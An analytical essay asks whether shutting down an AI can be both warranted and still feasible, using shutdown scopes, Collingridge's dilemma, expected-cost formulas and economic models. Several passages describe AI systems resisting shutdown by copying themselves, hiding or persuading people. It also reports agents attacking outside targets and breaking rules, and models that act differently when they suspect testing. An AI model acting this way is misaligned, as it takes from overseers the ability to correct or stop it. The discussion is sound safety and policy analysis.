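# Is there a window when shutting down an AI is both warranted and still feasible?

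## What the window is, and the argument that it may never open

Researchers and policymakers often treat shutting down an artificial intelligence (AI) system as the safeguard of last resort if the system begins to do serious harm or looks likely to. For this safeguard to work, shutdown must be warranted and feasible at the same time. It is warranted if, on the evidence available then, the expected harm it would prevent exceeds the expected losses from stopping. It is feasible if some actor has the technical means, the authority and enough support to carry it out. Some writers on AI risk suspect that the two conditions may never overlap. They reason that the case for shutdown becomes strong only once AI is very capable, and that by then the economy depends on it and the AI may be able to prevent its own shutdown.

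### What it takes to run an AI

A modern AI model is physically a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, a long computation that adjusts them little by little until the model performs well on a large body of examples. The file does nothing until a computer loads the weights into specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and uses them to turn an input into an output. This process is called inference.

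Training an AI model takes vastly more hardware than running it. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the option of restraining AI, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a few GPUs can run it. The weights of the leading open-weight models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Models are easy to copy, and a company that serves the public runs many copies of the same model at once, dividing requests among them.

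Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which authorities can find, and this makes an AI easier to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that switching off is a practical safeguard for a model on known infrastructure, because the operator can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware. But even an ordinary training run spreads copies of the model's weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett describes verifiable deletion, or proving to an outsider that no copy survives, as an unsolved problem. Cutting the power therefore ends a run but does not prevent someone from starting another.

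### Four meanings of "shut it down"

The phrase covers four actions of very different size, and people who argue about shutdown often slide from one to another without noticing.

The smallest shutdown is stopping one running copy of a model. An operator ends a process on a computer, and people using other copies notice nothing. Shutting down a whole model means stopping every copy. If only the developer holds the weights, the developer can do this by halting its own servers and refusing new requests. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because other people have the weights and run the model on their own machines.

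Shutting down one company's systems means stopping all its models together, including any that its staff use. This takes a decision by the company's leadership or an order from a government or court. Customers lose the older models they could otherwise have switched to.

The largest action is shutting down all frontier AI everywhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an "Off Switch" for this, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide for an extended period, perhaps decades. Candidates for that authority include the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states.

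The Off Switch covers both developing new AI and running existing AI, but development can be halted on its own. Barnett's plan would ban training runs above a set amount of computation while letting existing models keep running, provided they are not themselves catastrophically dangerous. Current users would keep their service, so this would be far less disruptive than a shutdown. Barnett warns that this option is available only until somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model. After that, authorities would have to control inference too, even on clusters small enough to escape notice today. If rival states did not trust each other's monitoring, their last resort would be to power off or disconnect their AI chips and let the other side's inspectors check, and only then would the restrictions come close to a worldwide shutdown.

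Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in. If a harmful process runs through several copies of a model in several firms, and other software acts on their outputs, ending one copy may change little. They list three assumptions behind a simple off switch: that people identify the danger in time, that they can trace it to components within their reach, and that interrupting those components does not create a greater hazard.

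### Measuring the window

The warrant point is the time at which shutdown first becomes warranted. The feasibility limit is the time after which nobody can carry the shutdown out any more. People also need time to notice the danger, decide, and act, and that time is the response lag. The window is what remains when one subtracts the other two quantities from the feasibility limit:

window = feasibility limit − warrant point − response lag

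If the result is zero or less, there is no usable window.

The response lag begins at the warrant point, not when someone raises the alarm. It includes any weeks that evidence sits in a log file or an unread test report before someone with authority concludes that a shutdown is warranted. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the response into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and add that these steps can overlap. For instance, an automatic limit can interrupt a system before any human understands what went wrong. The length of the lag therefore depends partly on choice and preparation.

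In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model in January and keeps the weights to itself. By 1 June, test results and incident reports warrant shutting down that one model.

| Case | Warrant point | Feasibility limit | Response lag | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company acts promptly | 1 June | 1 December | 2 months | 4 months |
| The company acts slowly | 1 June | 1 December | 7 months | −1 month |
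| Thieves publish the weights early | 1 June | 1 April | 2 months | −4 months |

In the first case, the company could hesitate for almost four more months and still shut the model down in time. In the second, shutdown stays feasible for six months after it becomes warranted, but the company still acts too late. In the third, responding faster wouldn't help, because outsiders were running the model before the evidence was strong enough to warrant shutdown. The company can still stop its own copies after the theft, though, so the window for that smaller action may still be open. Each of the four meanings of shutdown has its own warrant point, feasibility limit and lag.

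### Collingridge's dilemma

People worried about acting too late against machines long before there were computers to switch off. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler called for the destruction of every machine of every sort. He added that if someone replied that this was impossible, the reply would prove "that the mischief is already done". But being unable to do without machines shows dependence, which is not evidence of harm, so shutdown can stop being feasible without ever becoming warranted.

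In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, separated the question of whether controlling a technology is warranted from whether it is feasible. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes the two conditions he started from for avoiding a technology's harms: people must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. The dilemma is that these conditions tend to hold at different times. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to justify doing so, but by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

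Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen that air pollution or leaded petrol would become problems. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but roads, suburbs and industries had grown up around the car. Collingridge argued that technologies become hard to change because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

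Croy objects that the dilemma offers a false choice between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, because knowledge arrives by degrees. Nobody in 1990 could predict everything that would follow from electric cars, but forecasters could do much better than their predecessors in 1908. Collingridge, however, followed the philosopher Karl Popper in denying that anyone can justify a decision by its predicted results. He held that people choose technologies in ignorance, without usable probabilities. Defining "warranted" by expected harm means siding with Croy, since a substantial chance of a very large harm can then warrant a shutdown well before the harm is visible. Someone who agrees with Collingridge about prediction will doubt that a warrant point can come early.

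Experience since 1980 has been more encouraging than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, rejects the extreme reading that control always fails. Regulators cut car pollution after letting millions of dirty cars onto the road. Operators of nuclear plants and airlines built precaution into a limited number of facilities and routines without fully understanding how a disaster might unfold. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments with recombinant DNA while experts still disagreed about whether the danger was real. That last case matters most here because the biologists stopped first and gathered the evidence afterwards. Their advantages included conditional public funding and a small research community whose members knew each other.

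In the same article, control that lags behind and then catches up counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article also places AI among the diffuse, weakly defined technologies for which both knowledge and control are hard to obtain.

Writers on AI policy have recently taken up the dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies it to AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a harm only after it has become significant, and points out that Collingridge never thought the dilemma insurmountable. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, similarly argue that scholars of responsible innovation keep citing the dilemma but pass over much of what Collingridge proposed to do about it, such as keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment. The *International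 AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they leave society exposed.

Unlike the technologies in Collingridge's cases, an AI system might act to prevent or delay its own shutdown. Any feasibility limit on removing cars from the road comes entirely from the people who rely on them or profit from them. With AI, the system's own actions are a second possible cause of the limit.

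### The point of no return

The best-known version of the idea among people who work on AI risk comes from *The date of AI Takeover*. Kokotajlo argues there that people trying to reduce the risk should plan around the point of no return, the day they lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Forecasters often ask instead when AI might take over, and picture an AI in firm political control of the world, but Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could come years before that.

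Kokotajlo gives three examples. In one, a developer has built an AI with superhuman abilities and keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, many weak and specialised AIs have spread through the economy, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI that is good at little except persuasion has made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take the risk seriously.

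None of these examples requires an AI that resists shutdown. The first also shows why the scope of a shutdown matters. The developer can still switch off its own confined system, but this achieves little because its rivals carry on, and shutting down all frontier AI is infeasible. Kokotajlo's concept is broader than the feasibility limit because it covers every means of reducing the risk. Shutdown could become infeasible while other means, such as better methods of making AI safe, might still work.

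A reader objected in the comments that a point of no return exists only relative to some set of possible interventions. The reader gave the example of a one-kilogram ball falling from rest. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what net is available. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum each second, so a net that can hold X units will work until X/9.8 seconds have passed. The reader also argued that real influence is lost gradually over a long time. Anyone pessimistic about AI should therefore think that much of it went years ago, a little with each missed opportunity, and should not expect to find a single day on which everything was lost.

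Kokotajlo largely agreed. The post itself ends with the concession that control may be lost gradually over several years, or that the loss may have already begun. Kokotajlo replied to the critic that the definition starts from the influence a particular group has now and marks the time when most of it is gone. The critic still held that the loss is really gradual and that a single date is at best an approximation.

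The critic seems right about this, but the concept is still useful in a more modest form. We can specify who would carry out the shutdown, by what means, and whether the target is one copy, one model, one company's systems or all frontier AI. Feasibility is then a chance of success that declines over time. Suppose the chance that a government could shut down one company's systems falls steadily from 90% to 10% over two years. Someone who requires an 80% chance would put the feasibility limit at month 3, someone who accepts 50% would put it at month 12, and someone who accepts 20% would put it at month 21. The limit therefore depends on the chance of success someone chooses to require, and an honest estimate of it is a range.

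Some parts of the decline are also easier to undo than others. Barnett examines fifteen developments that could take away governments' option of restraint. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, six as difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI, and four as reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies. Publishing a model's weights permanently limits governments' ability to shut that model down, whereas a lack of political support can end after an election or a frightening accident.

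Nobody can currently predict when the window will close. Barnett finds no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had crossed a threshold, so Barnett advises them to act early.

### The argument in four premises

Some safety plans rely on checking whether an AI has become dangerously capable and shutting it down if so. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) writes that by the time the danger is real, it may be too late to stop the system from preventing its own shutdown. He also notes that people who could still order a shutdown may prefer to keep enjoying the AI's benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds the case of AI built into power grids, communication networks and the financial system, where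 switching it off might disrupt civilisation.

1. The grounds for shutting an AI down become sufficient only when it is highly capable.
2. Dependence on AI grows with its capability.
3. The power of an AI to resist shutdown grows with its capability.
4. The feasibility limit that dependence or resistance sets falls before the warrant point plus the response lag.

It follows that there is no usable window.

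Premise 1 rests on the obvious point that a weak system can do only limited damage. How capable a system must be to count as "highly capable" remains open. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop one that would do great harm, even if it could not do such harm itself. Anyone who accepts this will think shutdown is warranted at a lower level of capability, and so earlier.

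In premise 2, dependence means how much output or safety people would lose if someone withdrew the AI, and how long they would need to recover. Dependence can prevent a shutdown even when the off switch works. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from accident analysis to AI, describes controllers who recognise that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to. Their firm may need the revenue, essential services may run on the system, powerful investors may object, or the controllers may have staked their reputations on the project.

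Dependence on AI lowers support for a shutdown, so a shutdown stops being feasible sooner. It also increases the damage a shutdown would do, so a shutdown becomes warranted later, when it would avert enough harm to outweigh that damage. People who call a shutdown "too costly" may therefore mean that the harm averted wouldn't justify the damage, in which case the shutdown is unwarranted and nobody has missed an opportunity. Or they may mean that a shutdown would be justified but nobody will agree to it, which is the failure the argument predicts.

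As for premise 3, a more capable system would have more ways to copy itself, hide or persuade people. But these abilities limit our power to shut it down only if the system uses them, and Sienicki and Sienicki caution that not every capable AI will necessarily seek power or resist intervention.

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because quantities that rise together can cross their thresholds in any order. A child grows taller and heavier every year, but we cannot tell from this alone whether she will reach 150 centimetres before 40 kilograms. Similarly, danger, dependence and the power to resist may all increase with capability, but the danger may justify shutdown while the other two are still far from preventing it.

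A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Put capability on an arbitrary scale and let it rise by *r* points a month. Say that shutdown becomes warranted at level *w* and infeasible at level *f*, where *f* is whichever comes first, too much dependence or too much power to resist. With a response lag of *L* months,

window = (*f* − *w*) / *r* − *L*

Suppose *w* is 60, *f* is 80 and *L* is three months. If capability rises by 5 points a month, the thresholds are four months apart and the window lasts one month. If it rises by 10 points a month, they are two months apart and there is no window, even though the AI's dangers and defences are the same. If *f* is 50 instead, the window is negative at any speed. Premise 4 can therefore be true for two reasons. Either the thresholds come in the wrong order, in which case a faster response doesn't help, or they come in the right order but capability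 crosses the gap before anyone can act. The formula simplifies by assuming that dependence varies only with capability. Firms take time to rebuild their work around a new tool, so if capability grows very fast, dependence may trail behind it, and the limit that dependence sets would then come at a higher level of capability.

Sienicki and Sienicki make the same logical point about safety in general. If AI capabilities grow faster than society's capacity to control them, the gap between the two widens, but control may still be adequate if the safeguards started with a large enough margin. A steady gap is not reassuring if the starting position was already unsafe. Whether control is adequate depends on where the thresholds lie, which cannot be inferred from growth rates alone.

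Another weakness is that the premises use "AI" in different senses. The claims about grounds and resistance usually concern one new and very capable model. The claim about dependence usually concerns AI as a whole, most of which consists of models that have been in service for some time. A company can withdraw a model a few days after releasing it with little loss to its customers, even if they depend heavily on the previous version, because they can go back to that version. If the company has to shut down all its systems, customers lose the previous version too and must move to a competitor. If all frontier AI is shut down, they also lose the competitors' best models.

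## When shutting down an AI would be justified

Whether a shutdown is warranted depends on four quantities. Suppose that an AI will cause a catastrophe with probability *p* if it keeps running. The catastrophe would bring a loss *H*, a shutdown would avert it with probability *q*, and stopping would cost *K*. The expected harm averted is then *p* × *q* × *H*. People pay *K* whether or not the catastrophe was ever going to happen. Shutdown is therefore warranted when *p* × *q* × *H* exceeds *K*, which is the same as

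*p* > *K* / (*q* × *H*)

The cost *K* includes the output people lose while the AI is off, any deaths or injuries among those who relied on it, and the work of replacing it. It also includes lost benefits, such as medicines the AI would have helped discover. *K* is almost zero for shutting down one running copy. For shutting down all frontier AI, the lost benefits may be the largest part of *K*.

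An invented example shows how far the threshold can move. In it, *H* is 100, so *K* is a percentage of the loss from the catastrophe.

| Situation | *K* | *q* | Shutdown warranted if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model that few people rely on | 0.1 | 0.9 | about 0.1% |
| The same model once firms depend on it and copies may have spread | 5 | 0.3 | about 17% |

The threshold has risen 150-fold, by a factor of 50 because shutdown costs more and a factor of 3 because it is less likely to succeed. Dependence on the AI raises the cost, *K*, and the AI's resistance to shutdown lowers the chance of success, *q*. Both therefore delay the point at which shutdown is warranted and bring forward the point at which it stops being feasible. If the probability of catastrophe starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, it passes the original threshold in about three days and the new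 one after nearly 17 months.

Shutting down a model can therefore stop being warranted even as the model becomes more dangerous. If the probability was 1% when the model was new and is 10% now, shutting it down was warranted then but isn't now. Officials who declined to act at the start could be right to decline each time afterward, while the danger grew. Lawmakers who write a shutdown trigger into a statute face a related problem, because a fixed threshold suits only one level of cost.

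Both *q* and *K* also depend on the scope of the shutdown. When a company stops only its own systems, the cost *K* is modest, but *q* is low if a rival will release something just as dangerous six months later. Stopping all frontier AI raises *q* but also makes *K* much larger.

The formula also helps to separate a shutdown that isn't worth its cost from one that nobody can carry out. With *p* at 10%, shutting down the dependent model in the table would avert an expected loss of 3 at a cost of 5, so it isn't worth it. Somebody could still do it, though, and should if new evidence raised *p* to 20%. If nobody has the means or the authority, evidence won't make a shutdown possible. The two problems also have different remedies. A backup system that lets customers carry on without the model lowers *K*, but it doesn't give anyone the power to switch the model off.

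In extreme cases, an unwarranted shutdown looks like an infeasible one. With *K* at 40 and *q* at 0.3, the threshold is 133%, so even certainty of catastrophe would not warrant shutdown. That conclusion still depends on the costs of shutdown, and a less costly or more reliable way of stopping the AI would reverse it.

### Why a temporary stop needs less evidence

An operator who stops a model and keeps its weights can start it again later. Economists have studied the value of keeping such choices open since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to make irreversible decisions. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent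 to risk.

The reason is easiest to see in a two-period example about land from Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can develop the land now or wait, and development is permanent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the developed land will be worth 10 in later years and a 40% chance that it will be worth −10. If the planner develops now, the land's later value averages 2. A planner who waits will find out which value is correct and develop only in the good case, so waiting is worth 60% of 10, or 6. The difference of 4 is the option value, and developing now makes sense only if the extra income from starting early is greater than that. Fisher shows that option value is never negative, but it exists only because the planner learns something by waiting.

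The same reasoning applies to a suspect AI model. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after release, with a loss of 100. Withdrawing it permanently would mean a loss of 20 and avert an expected loss of only 10, so permanent withdrawal is unwarranted. Suspending it for three months would mean a loss of 1 and give researchers time to establish whether it is dangerous. If it is, the company withdraws it and loses 20 instead of 100. A 10% chance of saving 80 is worth 8, far more than the loss of 1 from suspension. On these invented figures, permanent withdrawal is warranted only if the probability of catastrophe is above 20%, while suspension is warranted above 1.25%.

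That result assumes perfect tests. If the tests caught only half of all dangerous models and never raised a false alarm, the threshold for suspending would double to 2.5%. If researchers learned nothing during the suspension, it would only delay the same risk.

The conclusion also depends on how people learn. Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information arrives even if no development takes place. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann agree with critics that the conclusion changes if only development produces the information. An oil company cannot know whether there is oil off the California coast until it drills exploratory wells. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal properties of forest plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann add that even where development is the only way to learn, a small amount may be enough.

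Researchers can discover some of an AI model's harms by testing it in a laboratory while it is suspended, but others will appear only once millions of people use it. Gans (2024) finds that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption can be the better policy, especially where adoption is reversible. This favours a limited release that the company can withdraw. That approach does not work for harms that nobody would survive, or for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

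A temporary stop is not perfectly reversible either. The OECD notes in its guide to cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be as permanent as the harms it is meant to prevent. A suspension might bankrupt a company, or a patient might die because a treatment came a year late. Arrow and Fisher treat irreversibility as a reason to count an action's benefits as smaller when weighing them against its costs, rather than as a reason to rule the action out.

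### Two economic models

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each of its many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and nobody knows in advance whether it will. If it does, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. A sector should adopt once

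gain now > (chance that the disaster strikes now) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (lasting loss from being stuck)

Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that one will never happen. In the worked example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The example also assumes that half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

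Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when things go wrong, and when future benefits are very large, a short delay takes away only a small part of them. Firms adopt too early because they bear only some of the damage.

After a disaster, sectors in this model may keep the technology for either of two reasons. Some cannot switch back to the old one, so shutdown is impossible. Others could switch back but would lose output, because the new technology still produces more than the old one even after subtracting the damage.

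The model supports caution about dependence, since every sector that adopts AI early may be unable to stop using it. It is weaker evidence for any particular timetable. The figure of 40 to 60 years depends largely on the assumption that a disaster takes decades to appear. If it took two years on average, people would reach the same confidence in a tenth of the time. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, 4% in the example, so it excludes the explosive growth some people expect from a fast takeoff.

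*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) assumes that AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year but brings a yearly risk of human extinction. In this model, it is best to run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the value today is roughly 6 years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, so the AI should run for a while. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so people should shut the AI down at once. Jones says that both risk figures are made up.

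If an AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, how long it should run depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, which economists call log utility, the AI should run for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, the AI should run for four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

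In a second version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. A higher γ means the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises, and γ = 1 is log utility.

| γ | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
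| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of death, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption and would lose everything by dying. Longer lives can justify a larger risk. Dying of cancer and dying because of AI are the same loss, so a cure for cancer can compensate for some risk from AI.

These cut-offs are another form of the formula at the start of this section. Let *H* be the value of a future with successful AI, and let *K* be the part of that value people lose by doing without AI. If shutdown always works (*q* = 1), the cut-off is *K*/*H*. If *q* were lower, the risk would have to be higher for a shutdown to be worthwhile.

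Jones notes that the models leave out the option of delaying AI while safety research lowers the risk. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think it is much worse. Accounting for either would strengthen the case for stopping. Jones (2025) estimates that society in effect spent 4% of GDP to reduce the risk of death from Covid, so people do sometimes accept a large *K* for a danger far short of extinction.

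### Stopping before the danger exists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for some twenty years, made the best-known case for stopping early in a March 2023 article for TIME. An open letter had just asked AI companies to pause training larger models for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for the shutdown of all large GPU clusters.

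He argued that nobody can calculate in advance when an AI will become able to overpower people, so a company could build one that can without noticing. People usually make technology safe by learning from its failures, but he thought nobody would survive this kind of failure to learn from it. He estimated that making such a system safe could take 30 years or more, based on the 60 years between the first ideas about AI and the systems of 2023. He therefore thought the halt had to begin before anyone built the dangerous system.

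Yudkowsky regards human extinction as the obvious result of building superhuman AI under present conditions. If *p* is close to 1, the formula favours stopping almost regardless of the harm that stopping would cause. However, the TIME article does little to establish that figure, because it relies mostly on what he and other researchers expect and on comparisons such as a ten-year-old playing chess against the best program. His prediction concerns AI much more capable than people, so it is not refuted by the fact that later models have not caused deaths on this scale.

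His point about unseen thresholds holds even without the near-certainty. If a company might not notice when its model becomes dangerous, waiting for clear evidence delays the response by an unknown amount of time, so even someone who puts *p* at 5% has reason to stop earlier. The claim that there is no second try holds for a system able to kill everyone, but people survive the failures of weaker systems, as when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets in 2026, and researchers can learn from those failures. The disagreement is over how much such lessons will apply to a far more capable system.

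The plan's other difficulty is that enforcing it could start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky wrote that allied countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk that its owner would retaliate with nuclear weapons. That risk belongs in *K*. If enforcement raised the chance of a nuclear war by 2 percentage points, and such a war would be 30% as bad as the AI catastrophe, this alone would add 0.6 to *K* on a scale where *H* is 100. For someone who puts *p* at 90% and *q* at 0.5, the halt averts an expected loss of 45, so the extra 0.6 hardly matters. With the same *q* but *p* at 1%, the halt averts only 0.5, and the risk of war is enough to rule it out.

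Yudkowsky invited this objection in an addendum, where he wrote that critics were free to argue that the treaty didn't justify the force it might require. He thought a plan that needs every country to sign voluntarily is impossible. A coalition of nuclear powers could decide to enforce a halt on the rest, which he considered extraordinary but possible, though he didn't expect them to do so. In his view, then, the shutdown is warranted and the nuclear powers have the means to carry it out, but it lacks support.

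Others reject a halt because it could not last for ever. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers it a bad habit of thought to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. The value of a five-year delay depends on what people can do in that time. Societies have held back valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and some vaccine trials.

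Yudkowsky also mentioned that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. If some AIs have interests, ending them would add to *K*. Keeping their weights so that the AIs could run again might reduce that harm, which is one more reason to prefer a reversible shutdown.

### Counting the deaths of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make extinction from AI a subject of academic study, but his recent work gives strong reasons against a long halt. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced AI might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

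In his simplest model, the only choice is whether to launch superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This cut-off is again *K* divided by *H*, measured in life-years. It is high because of the assumed 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the current 40, the cut-off would be 33%.

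Life expectancy is also a questionable way to judge a gamble like this. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he gives later years less weight, launching immediately is best in fewer cases, and the best delays are longer.

"Now or never" leaves out the choice that matters most here, which is to wait while safety improves. Bostrom derives the best waiting time as

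wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1 in 40) before a successful launch and *m*₁ (1 in 1,400) after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, and a risk of 19% remains at launch. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best wait is under four years and the remaining risk is about 3%. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting helps so little that it is best to launch immediately, with the risk still at 50%.

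Many readers will object to that last result, which follows from counting only people who are alive now. Bostrom says he leaves future generations for later work, and he cites his own 2003 argument that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. Counting those generations adds an enormous amount to *H*, while waiting a few decades adds little to *K*. The answer also varies among people alive now, since someone who is 80 or seriously ill has much less time to wait than a healthy teenager.

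In the more detailed versions, safety research speeds up once a system with the dangerous abilities exists, because researchers can study the system directly and use it to help them. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He thinks the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. It could come so early that people dismiss the next warning, it could push research into military programmes, or it could become a permanent ban.

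The late pause works only if someone can hold back a finished system. In the models, catastrophe comes only at launch, and a decision-maker chooses when to launch. In practice, a company might already be running the system internally, thieves might steal the weights, or competitors might catch up. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing and that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead.

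Uncertainty about whether a later pause can be imposed can be enough to favour stopping sooner. Suppose a late pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, but there is an even chance of imposing it. The expected risk is 12.5%. An earlier stop that was certain to happen would be safer if it brought the risk below 12.5%, even though researchers would learn less from it.

### What the extra time buys

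Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, changed his mind about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He says that studying the dangers of advanced AI on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have these abilities, and researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

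In the formula, *q* for a temporary stop is the chance that whatever people learn or build during the stop prevents the catastrophe. Amodei claims that this chance was close to zero in 2023 and has since become substantial. He proposes pacing AI development rather than halting it, which would give up fewer of AI's benefits than Yudkowsky's proposal.

Amodei's argument against an earlier pause is persuasive for experiments on models but less so for the other work a pause would allow. Governments could have used an extra year in 2023 to write laws, set up inspections or learn to track chips, none of which required a more capable model. Amodei says that society needs time to deliberate about AI, and that was as true three years earlier. His conclusion also suits him as the head of an AI company that built its business in those years.

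Waiting for better models to study also uses up the time people have left to stop. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly behaved agents could take over the entire internet. If he is right about both, researchers have only recently acquired models worth pausing to study, and may have less than a year to begin.

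## Whether evidence of danger arrives in time

Anyone deciding whether to shut down an AI needs to estimate *p*, the probability of catastrophe. They can reason about how AI is likely to behave before it is built, test existing models, or wait for a serious accident and study it. The later the evidence arrives, the more people it usually persuades. The argument's first premise, that the grounds for a shutdown become sufficient only when AI is highly capable, amounts to a prediction that reasoning and early tests won't be enough to justify one.

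### What theory can establish

Theory could in principle warrant a shutdown years ahead, because people can reason about a dangerous system before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky's case for a worldwide halt is mostly theoretical. But people who know the same arguments arrive at very different values of *p*, and there is no agreed way to settle who is right. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims, calls the science of losing control of AI nascent. She points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that helps to improve AI might suddenly produce something far more dangerous.

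After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in the summer of 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that events had matched "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels than he had expected. The attack supports those who had warned that capable agents would cheat and break rules in pursuit of a goal. It gives weaker support to their further prediction that much more capable systems will overpower everyone, because a person could accept that the warning was right and still think developers will fix the problem in time.

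### Tests, and reassurance that rests on weakness

Tests can reveal danger before a model does damage. Developers give a model tasks that show what it can do, and put it in situations where it might deceive people or break rules. Models often suspect they are being tested, which weakens this evidence, as METR (2026) noted in its review of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

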